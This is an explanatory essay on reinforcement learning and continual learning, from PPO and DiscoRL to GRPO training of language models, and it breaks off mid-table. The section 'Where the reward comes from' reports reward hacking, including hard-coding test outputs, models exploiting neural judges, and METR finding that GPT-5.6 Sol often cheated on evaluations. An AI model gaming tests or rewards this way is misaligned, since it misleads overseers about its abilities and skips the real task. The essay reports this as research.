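A system that improves from 0.2 to 0.4 out of 1 has a gain of 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, gained 25.4%. When the same model kept a notepad instead, it gained 18.2%. ACE, a more elaborate memory system running on GPT-5.4, gained 8.6% and cost the most. Agents often stuck to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback contradicted them.

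Written memories can therefore cause problems much like forgetting and interference:

- *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) found that a rule that helps with one kind of task can do harm when the agent retrieves it for every task.
- Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, found that memory often helped little, and sometimes hurt, when the tasks weren't designed to build on each other.
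- *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares memories that a model writes all at once with memories that it keeps revising. The title gives the main finding.

Results also depend on the model and the subject. *ContinualSkillBench* gave agents 100 connected tasks in each of five fields. Working through them in order generally helped, but by very different amounts.

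*Continual Learning Exam* tests newer models on 120 professional jobs, each with five levels that build on earlier ones. The best of its 17 systems, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 28 jobs, even with feedback and a second attempt at each level. These results don't show that poor continual learning caused the failures. To pass a level, an agent must meet every requirement, and levels have about 27 on average. An agent that met each one 97% of the time would pass only about 44% of levels if its mistakes were independent. The automatic grader also disagreed with people on about 3% of requirements, which could affect more than half of the levels. The paper acknowledges that measuring the benefit of retained knowledge would require another run that erases the agent's memory before each job.

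Neither benchmark tested agents that update their weights. The results show that frozen models with memory still learn much less than they could, but not that continual training would do better.

Context is also limited. An agent that reads and writes 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a day would fill a million-token context in ten days. It would then have to summarise older material, store it elsewhere and retrieve it when needed, or discard it. Periodic retraining can move some of that experience into the weights. Dohare and colleagues note that developers commonly train a new network from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. A company can spread that cost over millions of users, but retraining is a poor way to teach one household robot that its owner moved the plates this morning.

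## How much code and tuning working agents need

Published programs show how long a complete learner becomes once it has most of its supporting components. According to the draft tutorial *Building a Reasoning Model*, a 2016 program by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, learns Pong with the policy gradient in 130 lines of code. CleanRL is a collection of single-file learning programs by Shengyi Huang and colleagues. Its documentation gives 340 lines for the version of PPO that plays Atari games. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a complete pipeline for a small chatbot, is longer than both. It pretrains a language model, fine-tunes it on conversations, improves its mathematics by reinforcement learning and serves it on a web page.

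| Program | Lines | What it learns | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning (pseudocode) | 10 | Small mazes and card games | The maze or game |
| Karpathy's Pong learner | 130 | Pong from pixels | A numerical library, the Atari emulator |
| CleanRL's PPO for Atari | 340 | Atari games, one at a time | PyTorch, the emulator, the search for good settings |
| *nanochat* | 8,304 | Simple conversation and a little school mathematics | PyTorch and other libraries, the training text, the search for good settings |

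All four are well below Carmack's tens of thousands of lines. The counts also depend on the programmer's style. *nanochat-d24* (2026), a user's adaptation of *nanochat*, fits pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning into one file of about 2,000 lines.

PyTorch, the library that calculates the gradients, has well over a million lines. Leaving it out barely weakens the claim that the program is short, because the library contains almost nothing about any particular task. The training text matters much more. Karpathy trained a larger version of *nanochat*'s model on 38 billion tokens, or about 180 billion characters by his conversion rate, which is roughly 550,000 times the length of the program. Reinforcement learning contributed only a little to the small model, raising its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 4.6% to 7.6%.

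The table also leaves out the experiments that people ran to choose the settings. The settings add little code, but choosing them can take far more work than writing the program.

### PPO's formula and the code around it

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, has a core that fits on one line. The agent collects a batch of experience and then adjusts its policy to maximise the average of

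min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here A is the advantage of an action, and ρ is the probability the new policy gives that action divided by the probability the old policy gave it. The clip function limits ρ to a range, usually 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.5, and the action's advantage is 2. If the new policy gives it 0.55, then ρ = 1.1 and the formula gives 2.2. At 0.7, ρ is 1.4, but the clip limits the result to 2.4, so raising the probability above 0.6 doesn't increase the result. The minimum matters when the policy has moved in the wrong direction. If the advantage is −2 and ρ has risen to 1.4, the formula uses the lower of −2.8 and −2.4, so the agent can still improve the result by lowering the probability.

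PPO's predecessor, TRPO, limits the size of each policy change with a more complicated calculation. PPO usually scored higher, and many people credited the clip. Logan Engstrom and colleagues tested that explanation in 2020. In a popular PPO program, they found nine "code-level" changes outside the core algorithm, including rescaling the rewards, normalising the observations and gradually reducing the step size. They then ran both algorithms on simulated robots, with and without such changes. The table shows average rewards.

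| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without the code-level changes | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the code-level changes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with the code-level changes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

Most of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from code changes outside its formula. On the walker, PPO without these changes did slightly worse than TRPO, and adding them raised its score by 557 points. On the humanoid, TRPO with the changes beat PPO with them. A version of PPO that kept the changes but dropped the clip did about as well as full PPO on the hopper and the humanoid.

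Huang and colleagues counted 37 such details in 2022 while reproducing the results of OpenAI's PPO program. Thirteen apply to PPO in general, nine to Atari, nine to robot control, five to agents with an LSTM memory, and one to tasks in which the agent makes several choices at once. Some are harmless constants, such as a small number in the Adam optimiser that is set to 10⁻⁵ instead of the usual 10⁻⁸. Others build in knowledge about the tasks, which makes the program less general even if the code for them takes only a few lines. For example, the Atari version presses the fire button at the start of games that won't begin without it, and it treats losing a life as the end of an episode.

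Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues at Google tested the choices more systematically, putting more than 50 into one program and training over 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks. Normalising the observations was important. It also helped to start the policy's last layer with weights about 100 times smaller, so that the first actions hardly depended on the observations. Clipping the value function's updates, which Engstrom and colleagues had counted among PPO's code-level changes, made the agents perform worse.

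If each of 50 choices had only two options, a programmer could record the best combination in 50 bits, or about six characters, but would have to find it among about 10¹⁵ combinations.

### Random seeds and different versions of the same algorithm

Results also vary by chance, which makes it hard to tell which details matter. A *random seed* is the number that determines a program's random choices, including the network's first weights. In 2018 Peter Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed so much that the difference would have been significant on a standard statistical test. Many papers at the time compared algorithms using five runs or fewer.

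Henderson and colleagues also compared different people's implementations of the same algorithm and found that they performed very differently with the same settings. A researcher who published only the central equation and the settings therefore hadn't given others enough information to reproduce the result.

### What Rainbow added to DQN

In 2017, Matteo Hessel and colleagues at DeepMind introduced Rainbow, which combined six improvements to DQN and raised the median Atari score from 79% to 223% of a human's. They then removed each improvement in turn and trained the agent again.

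| Addition | What it does | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised replay | Replays surprising transitions more often | Large drop in the median score |
| Multi-step returns | Adds up three real rewards before bootstrapping | Large drop, both early and at the end |
| Distributional learning | Predicts the probabilities of different returns | No early effect, but the agent fell behind after about 40 million frames |
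| Noisy networks | Adds noise to the weights, with a learned strength, to make the agent explore | Smaller drop overall; some games improved |
| Duelling networks | Estimates the value of the state and the advantage of each action separately | Little change in the median |
| Double Q-learning | Chooses and scores the next action with different networks | Little change in the median |

Double Q-learning clearly improved plain DQN when van Hasselt and colleagues added it. Hessel and colleagues suggest that Rainbow gained little from it because Rainbow's distributional method could only represent returns between −10 and 10. Many real returns were higher, so the agent was more likely to underestimate them than overestimate them. Removing one part therefore measures what that part adds to a particular combination, which can be very different from what it adds alone. Testing every combination of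 six additions would require training 64 agents on every game, with several seeds each.

### Tuning in more recent agents

An improved algorithm may also need more tuning. In 2024 Jacob Adkins, Michael Bowling and Adam White proposed comparing an agent's performance with settings tuned for each task to its performance with one group of settings for every task. A large gap means that the agent relies on tuning. They tested several ways of normalising the data in PPO and concluded that some apparent improvements may have come from greater reliance on tuning. DreamerV3 is an encouraging exception because it used nearly the same settings for more than 150 tasks.

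The length of training can also change which algorithm looks better. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) compared a multi-agent version of PPO with Disco103, a learning rule that a DeepMind program discovered, on tasks in which agents have to cooperate. In a navigation task, PPO was ahead after about 131,000 steps, but Disco103 was ahead after about a million.

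The choice of partner mattered even more. In a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with PPO scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. They had learned rigid habits that caused collisions with anyone who didn't share them. Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. Luo and Li also tried nine combinations of two settings in 432 runs and found that their main results weren't caused by an unlucky choice of settings. Few researchers have the resources to check every result this way.

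### Letting a program find the learning rule

If people find good learning rules by trial and error, a program might be able to do the same. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) called it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to ideas as basic as value functions. The program in that paper searched for a learning rule using simple tasks such as grid worlds, and the rule it found also worked on Atari games.

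Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe a much larger search at Google DeepMind. The full paper, *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, appeared in *Nature*. In Q-learning, a person wrote the formula for the target. In DiscoRL, a neural network called the *meta-network* produces the targets, and the search trains this network:

1. A large group of agents plays many different games. Each agent outputs a policy π, some ordinary estimates of value, and two lists of numbers, y and z, that have no set meaning. The list y depends on the situation, and z also depends on the action.
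2. The meta-network reads a short stretch of an agent's experience, including its outputs and rewards. It reads backwards from the last step, so the target for one step can depend on what happened later. It then produces targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ.
3. The agent changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets.
4. After several such updates, the program estimates how a small change to the meta-network would have changed the agents' rewards. It adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have increased them.

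In the third step, the agent reduces the loss

L = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L(value and other standard predictions)

where D measures how far an output is from its target. If z contained value estimates and the meta-network computed the usual TD target, the agent would be doing something close to Q-learning. But the search can also give y and z meanings that nobody thought of.

The fourth step uses the chain rule from calculus. Suppose that raising one weight in the meta-network by 1 would have made one of an agent's weights 0.1 larger after its updates, and that each unit increase in the agent's weight raises the agent's return by 3. Raising the meta-network's weight by 1 would then add about 0.3 to the return, so the program raises that weight. The program does this calculation for hundreds of thousands of weights and averages the results over all the agents.

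The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first the agents learn nothing useful. By the end of the search, its targets for one step depend strongly on the agent's predictions for later steps, a form of bootstrapping that the search found by itself. Some of the learned predictions rise sharply before large rewards, and others carry information about how random the agent's future choices will be.

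### How well the discovered rule works

DeepMind found the first rule, Disco57, by searching on 57 Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the paper, agents trained with Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on those games, where 1 is the human tester's score. This was higher than the score of any published rule designed by people, including MuZero's. The 13.86 isn't comparable to BBF's 1.045, because BBF had only two hours of play per game.

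Games that weren't used in the search are a better test of the rule. Disco57 beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and was competitive on Crafter, a simple survival game. On NetHack, a very complicated dungeon game, it would have placed third in a 2021 competition without using any rewards or subtasks designed for the game.

To find a second rule, Disco103, DeepMind added ProcGen and a set of 3D tasks to the search. Disco103 did about as well as the first rule on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. This suggests that a greater variety of games leads to a more general rule.

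The search took a lot of computing power. Finding Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 TPU cores (Google's AI processors), and finding Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores. The best version of Disco57 appeared after about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in total. That is only about as much experience as three full training runs on each game, and a research team can easily use more to develop a rule by hand.

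People also designed much of the system surrounding the rule, including the agent's network, the form of the loss and the search method. The strongest results come from games in which the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, so there is much less evidence about robots.

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) tested Disco103 on six small tasks, with small networks and 4 million steps per agent. DQN scored higher on four of them. The test doesn't show Disco103 at its best, since DeepMind developed it with larger networks and longer training. But it does show that a rule that is excellent in one setting can do worse than a much older rule in another.

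### Is a learned rule short?

Asystemoffields reports that the meta-network in *disco-103*, a community version of the released rule, has 754,778 weights. At four bytes each, they take up about 3 megabytes, as much as 75,000 lines of ordinary code. Written out in full, Disco103, the best rule on Atari, is therefore over 200 times as long as CleanRL's whole PPO program.

But the program that found the rule doesn't contain those weights. Oh and colleagues made every part of the search deterministic, so anyone who runs the same program with the same seed and games should get the same weights. The Kolmogorov complexity of the rule is therefore at most the combined length of the search program and the games. Recreating the weights from this shorter description would take about 120,000 core-hours. AIXItl similarly trades a shorter program for more computing time, but it would take impossibly long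 to run, while DeepMind completed this search in less than three days.

A learned rule might also have a shorter equivalent. Researchers have trained a network to replace part of PPO's objective, studied what it learned, and written a formula based on it that also worked well. Some searches produce ordinary code directly. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of search, including one in which a language model proposes the code. The resulting program may be short and readable, but finding it this way requires a pretrained language model.

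The games are harder to account for. All 57 Atari cartridges fit in less than a megabyte, but the 3D tasks run on a large game engine. People also designed the games to be learnable, with goals, feedback and a range of difficulty. If a short program could generate equally useful games, people would have to supply much less.

Gaspard tried this with games made from random neural networks. The state is a list of 32 numbers, and a random network determines how each of four actions changes it. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent chooses the same action as a hidden random strategy, and the other half depends on a random score for the next state. Each game ends after 128 steps. A search on 16 of these games took about 225 million steps, less than 1% of the experience used for Disco57.

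The table compares the resulting rule with others on the six small tasks. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

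Random games evidently taught the meta-network something about learning in general, because its average score beat the untrained rule's on every task. It still did worse than DQN on all six tasks, and its results were unreliable. On Space Invaders, three of its five agents scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34. On four new random games, by contrast, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. The random games may therefore be too similar to one another and too different from games that people design. For example, they give a reward at every step, so an agent rarely has to plan far ahead.

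Gaspard ran the search only once and had too little computing power to find out whether more training or more varied games would close the gap. The games also weren't purely random, because he kept only those in which Double DQN, a rule designed by people, could beat simple patterns of actions. He did this to make sure there was something to learn in each game.

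## Reinforcement learning on top of pretrained language models

The most general AI systems of 2026 are pretrained language models that their developers then improved with reinforcement learning. The leading companies keep their exact methods secret, but the published algorithms for this stage are about as short as PPO. The model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and each action adds one token. An episode is a complete answer, and the reward usually comes only at the end.

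### GRPO and the success rate it needs

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced the best-known of these rules, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
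4. The model makes every token in an above-average answer more likely and every token in a below-average answer less likely, using PPO's clipped formula. A small penalty discourages it from moving too far from an earlier version of itself.

Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one answer is right, it gets +2.65, so rare successes have a larger effect. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

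PPO normally needs a second network, about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. This prediction is difficult when the model may later correct what it has just written. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared PPO with GRPO on competition mathematics. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with PPO's usual settings, and nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO removes the second network and a setting that people have to tune.

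The rule works only if the model sometimes succeeds. The table shows how often a group of eight answers contains both right and wrong ones.

| Chance that one answer is right | Groups the model can learn from |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0008% |

The last row roughly matches the 20-choice chain for an agent that acts at random. A success rate of 0.1% is what a model would get by guessing on the AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Those successes would be luck, so reinforcing them would teach the model nothing about mathematics. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens would succeed far less often, writing a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts.

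### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek tested how much GRPO could improve a pretrained model's reasoning without any examples of good reasoning. It started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion weights trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Developers usually fine-tune such a model on example answers before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried. It gave the model only a short template with a place for the reasoning, followed by the answer. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for using the correct format.

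At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, its score on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model had also learned to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. Some of the improvement depended on the maximum answer length. When DeepSeek doubled it after 8,200 steps, both the score and the length of the answers jumped.

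This training took about 101,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 2.7 million for pretraining. DeepSeek also tried two more elaborate methods but dropped them because they worked less well than the simpler one. One was a tree search like AlphaZero's, which performed poorly because text has far more possible continuations than a board game and because an accurate value network was hard to train. The other used a model to score each step of the reasoning, but DeepSeek found the steps hard to define and the scores easy for the trained model to exploit.

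The results depended heavily on the pretrained model. DeepSeek's early attempts with networks of 7 billion and 16 billion weights failed to improve on the AIME, and their longer answers became repetitive. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the same approach worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had trained specially for mathematics. DeepSeek's version scored 22.3% on the AIME, while Alibaba's own fine-tuned version scored 7.9%.

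The claim that R1-Zero learned to reason without human examples applies only to the second stage, reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematical reasoning and code, including many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. According to the paper, pretraining supplies plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning can select the good ones.

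R1-Zero was also a poor product because it mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning and scored only 46.6% on a test of following instructions. To make DeepSeek-R1, the version for the public, DeepSeek added thousands of conversational examples, a reward for keeping to one language, about 800,000 supervised examples, and two networks trained to judge helpfulness and safety. The instruction-following score rose to 83.3%, but the AIME score hardly changed, at 79.8%. The short rule had already produced most of the mathematical ability, and much of the added training served to make the model pleasant and useful.

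### Improving the recipe

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes an open-source system that makes several changes to GRPO. Its developers added the changes one at a time while training Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights, and reported its scores on the 2024 AIME.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
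| + let unlikely tokens become more likely faster | 38 |
| + penalise answers that come close to the limit | 41 |
| + give every token equal weight | 42 |
| + use only groups with both right and wrong answers | 50 |

DeepSeek's training had brought the same pretrained model to a score of 47. Each change takes only a few lines of code, but together they raised the score by two thirds. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth about 3.3 points, and the smaller differences may be noise. Each change's measured gain also depends on the order in which the changes were added, as it did for Rainbow, because each was compared with a different version.

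The second change, *clip-higher*, is meant to preserve exploration. PPO usually limits the relative increase in a token's probability to 20% per round of updates, so a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% has practically no limit. This favours what the model already tends to write, so *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 28%. DeepSeek had used a much looser clip for R1, which took effect only when an answer had become 11 times as likely. DeepSeek warned that a tight clip could block learning from many tokens.

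Weighting every token equally corrects a bias in the original formula, which averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging across answers. Under that formula, a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer, so training only weakly discourages long, rambling mistakes.

The last change, *dynamic sampling*, drops groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, because the model learns nothing from them. The program keeps generating answers to new questions until it has a full batch of mixed groups. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being right, it needs about 125 groups of eight to find a useful one. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns about this extra computation, and in its smaller experiments DAPO worked best without dynamic sampling. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling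 but amplifies the advantages according to the question's difficulty.

### How the gains grow with computation

In October 2025, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues published a study of these details that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They found that the success rate on new problems of the same kind follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

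Here C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 30% with a ceiling of 60%, C_mid is 1,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The model reaches 45% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 52.5% after 3,000 and 57% after 9,000.

A method that looks better early may have a lower ceiling, so short tests can be misleading. Most of the choices that Khatri and colleagues tested, such as how to rescale the advantages, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling itself. Calculating the network's final outputs with greater numerical precision, which is separate from the learning rule, raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Starting from a larger pretrained model also raised it.

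Researchers combined the best choices into one recipe, and the early part of a run was a good predictor of its result at 100,000 GPU-hours. Large runs can therefore be planned with less guesswork. The results also suggest that applying the same rule repeatedly to the same model and questions eventually stops helping.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

*DeepSeekMath* had already reported that after reinforcement learning, the model's most common answer to a problem was right more often, but the chance that at least one of many answers was right didn't increase. The training seemed to make the model more likely to give good answers it could already produce.

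Yang Yue and colleagues tested this more widely in 2025 with a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. Suppose a pretrained model has a 5% chance of solving each of 90 problems out of 100 and no chance on the other 10. After training, it always solves 60 problems and never solves the other 40. Training has raised its pass@1 from 4.5% to 60% but lowered its pass@256 from about 90% to 60%.

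Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them with dozens or hundreds. In one mathematics test with a 32-billion-weight model, the pretrained version was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. The pretrained models could also solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

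Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. For example, 256 random guesses at an AIME answer have a 23% chance of being right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the reasoning behind rare successes and found valid solutions. Luck is also much less likely to explain success in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests. A more practical objection is that a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts isn't much use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right, so making that ability reliable is valuable even if the ability isn't new.

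Experiments with deliberately useless rewards further supported the idea that training mostly strengthens behaviors the model already had. Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards and measured its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| For correct answers | 29.1 |
| For answers that match a wrong solution | 24.1 |
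| At random | 21.4 |
| For the correct format only | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, but training with them raised the share of this model's answers that contained Python code from 65% to more than 90%. The model wrote the code while working on a problem, without running it, and its answers were more accurate when they included code. Shao and colleagues think the increase in code came from the clip in GRPO, which favours outputs the model is already likely to produce.

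The same useless rewards did little for models from the Llama and OLMo families, so this result doesn't show that rewards never matter. Mingqi Wu and colleagues offered another explanation, that Qwen2.5 had seen the test questions during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word more than half the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards helped. Gains by Qwen models on old mathematics tests are therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

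Nvidia's ProRL is the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues. Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. Training kept the model close to an earlier version of itself, and the team regularly updated that version so the model could keep changing. The trained model usually solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains in pass@k were largest where the starting model was weakest, and small or absent where it was already strong.

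GRPO can't learn from a group of attempts that all fail completely, but many of ProRL's puzzles and programming tasks gave partial credit, so the model could improve from 10% of a solution to 20% before it found a whole one. The starting model had also already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so ProRL didn't teach it to reason from nothing.

A more controlled experiment suggests how new abilities can develop. In 2025 Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model some made-up operations on words, such as reversing a word or doubling each letter, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that combined two operations. The model learned to combine three or more, which it hadn't practised, and also became better at combining steps in a different task. Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same problems didn't have this effect. Combining the operations can count as a new skill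 even though the model already knew each one, since most new skills that people learn also combine old ones.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also controlled the pretraining, by training models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems. Reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only on problems that were hard for the pretrained model but not completely out of reach. On types of problems that pretraining had already covered well, it only made the model more reliable. Skills carried over to a new setting only if the model had seen that setting at least occasionally in pretraining. These findings fit both Yue's results and ProRL's, and the choice of problems explains much of the disagreement between them.

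The largest models of 2026 do far better than earlier models on tasks designed to be unfamiliar. Nobody outside the companies that built them can say how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, because outsiders can't give the pretrained versions hundreds of attempts at the same tasks.

### Where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning on a language model requires a *verifier*, a program or model that scores the language model's answers, and a large supply of tasks. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

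Even simple verifiers take work to build. The original tests for more than 7,600 competition programming problems weren't public, so DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generated test cases. DeepSeek discarded test cases that rejected known correct solutions and, of the rest, kept those that rejected known wrong ones. The verifier can still reward bad reasoning. A model that guesses on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time, so two answers in a group of eight may be right by luck. GRPO would give each of them an advantage of +1.73.

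R1's scores show how much the supply of tasks matters. The comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, a conventional chatbot made from the same pretrained model.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |

DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to test, and its model improved much less there than on tasks with more training, even though the learning rule was the same. A company that wants a model to do office work or run experiments may need to put far more effort into building realistic environments with reliable scores than into the learning rule.

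A model can also earn reward without doing what the designers wanted, which is called *reward hacking*. For example, if a programming task rewards passing three visible tests, the model can write a program that recognises those three inputs and prints the expected outputs. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning because models learned to exploit them during long training. It needed them to judge qualities like helpfulness, but used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. *DeepSeek-R1* predicts that machines will surpass people at any task a verifier can score reliably, but calls tasks that are harder to score, like writing, an open challenge.

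Gaming also makes abilities hard to measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often cheated. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours when counting cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when counting it as success, and considers neither figure robust. A training program with the same loopholes would have rewarded the cheating.

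Absolute Zero's programming puzzles show that people don't have to write every reward themselves, but few of the things people do can be checked as strictly as code can by running it.

### The software around the model

A trained model also needs a *harness*, the software that manages its context, tools and memory during a task. The harness determines what the model sees at each step. If the model learns on its 20th move that red tiles are dangerous, but the harness has deleted that information by the 500th, the model has to learn it again.

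Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, depend heavily on this kind of memory. The test consists of small games without instructions, so the player must discover the controls, the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September 2026, reports two scores for the same model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

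The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The higher score is equally valid for judging what a complete system can do, but it measures the model and the harness together. If the harness contains nothing specific to the games, it is a general supporting component, like a replay buffer or a recurrent memory, and its code could be short. OpenAI may also have trained the model to use the harness's features well, in which case the harness might help another model less.

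The difference also complicates the debate about continual learning. With the right harness, Astra learns the rules of an unfamiliar game almost perfectly, even though its weights don't change during play. This suggests that context can largely replace weight updates over the length of a game, but it doesn't show whether the same holds over months of work.

### Sutton's objection to human text

Sutton objects to starting from a pretrained model. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"*, he thinks a model should discover knowledge through experience instead of having developers build it in at design time. In his interview with Sequoia, he makes the same objection to synthetic data (text and tasks that programs generate once human text runs short) and calls relying on it "a big mistake". Javed argues in the same interview that people still have to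 decide which synthetic data are good. He says people would have to work out how a drone that navigates by echo, like a bat, should fly before they could write useful training data for it, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights.

R1-Zero only partly fits this criticism. During reinforcement learning, it improved by trying things and observing the results, which is learning from experience in Sutton's sense, and nobody showed it how to solve the problems. But people chose the questions and supplied the answers, and it stopped learning when training ended.

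Sutton expects that future robots won't learn from scratch, because it will be easier to copy an experienced robot and let the copy continue learning. The copy would therefore start with pretrained weights. He objects to getting those weights from text, as today's language models do, and to freezing them after training. A model pretrained on text that kept learning from its own actions would address only the second objection.

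### Pretraining with rewards

In *Position: General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) propose replacing pretraining on text with reward-based pretraining. They argue that a model trained to predict the next token can rely on superficial patterns. From examples like "5 + 3 = 8", it may learn that an equals sign follows the second number without learning to add. Reinforcement learning then starts from these patterns and may never move beyond them.

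In the first test, models from 2024 averaged 12% on simple tasks in one obscure programming language and 29% in another, even with the full rules in the prompt. They could easily do the same tasks in Python. OpenAI's o1, which had gone through extensive reinforcement learning, did best in the first language but sorted a five-item list correctly only 1% of the time. These models are now old, so the result is better evidence about next-token training at the time than about current systems.

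The main experiment used Go on a 9 × 9 board. One agent learned only from rewards. Others first imitated games by the top 100 human players and then learned from rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the imitated policy.

| Opponent | Win rate of the agent trained only on rewards |
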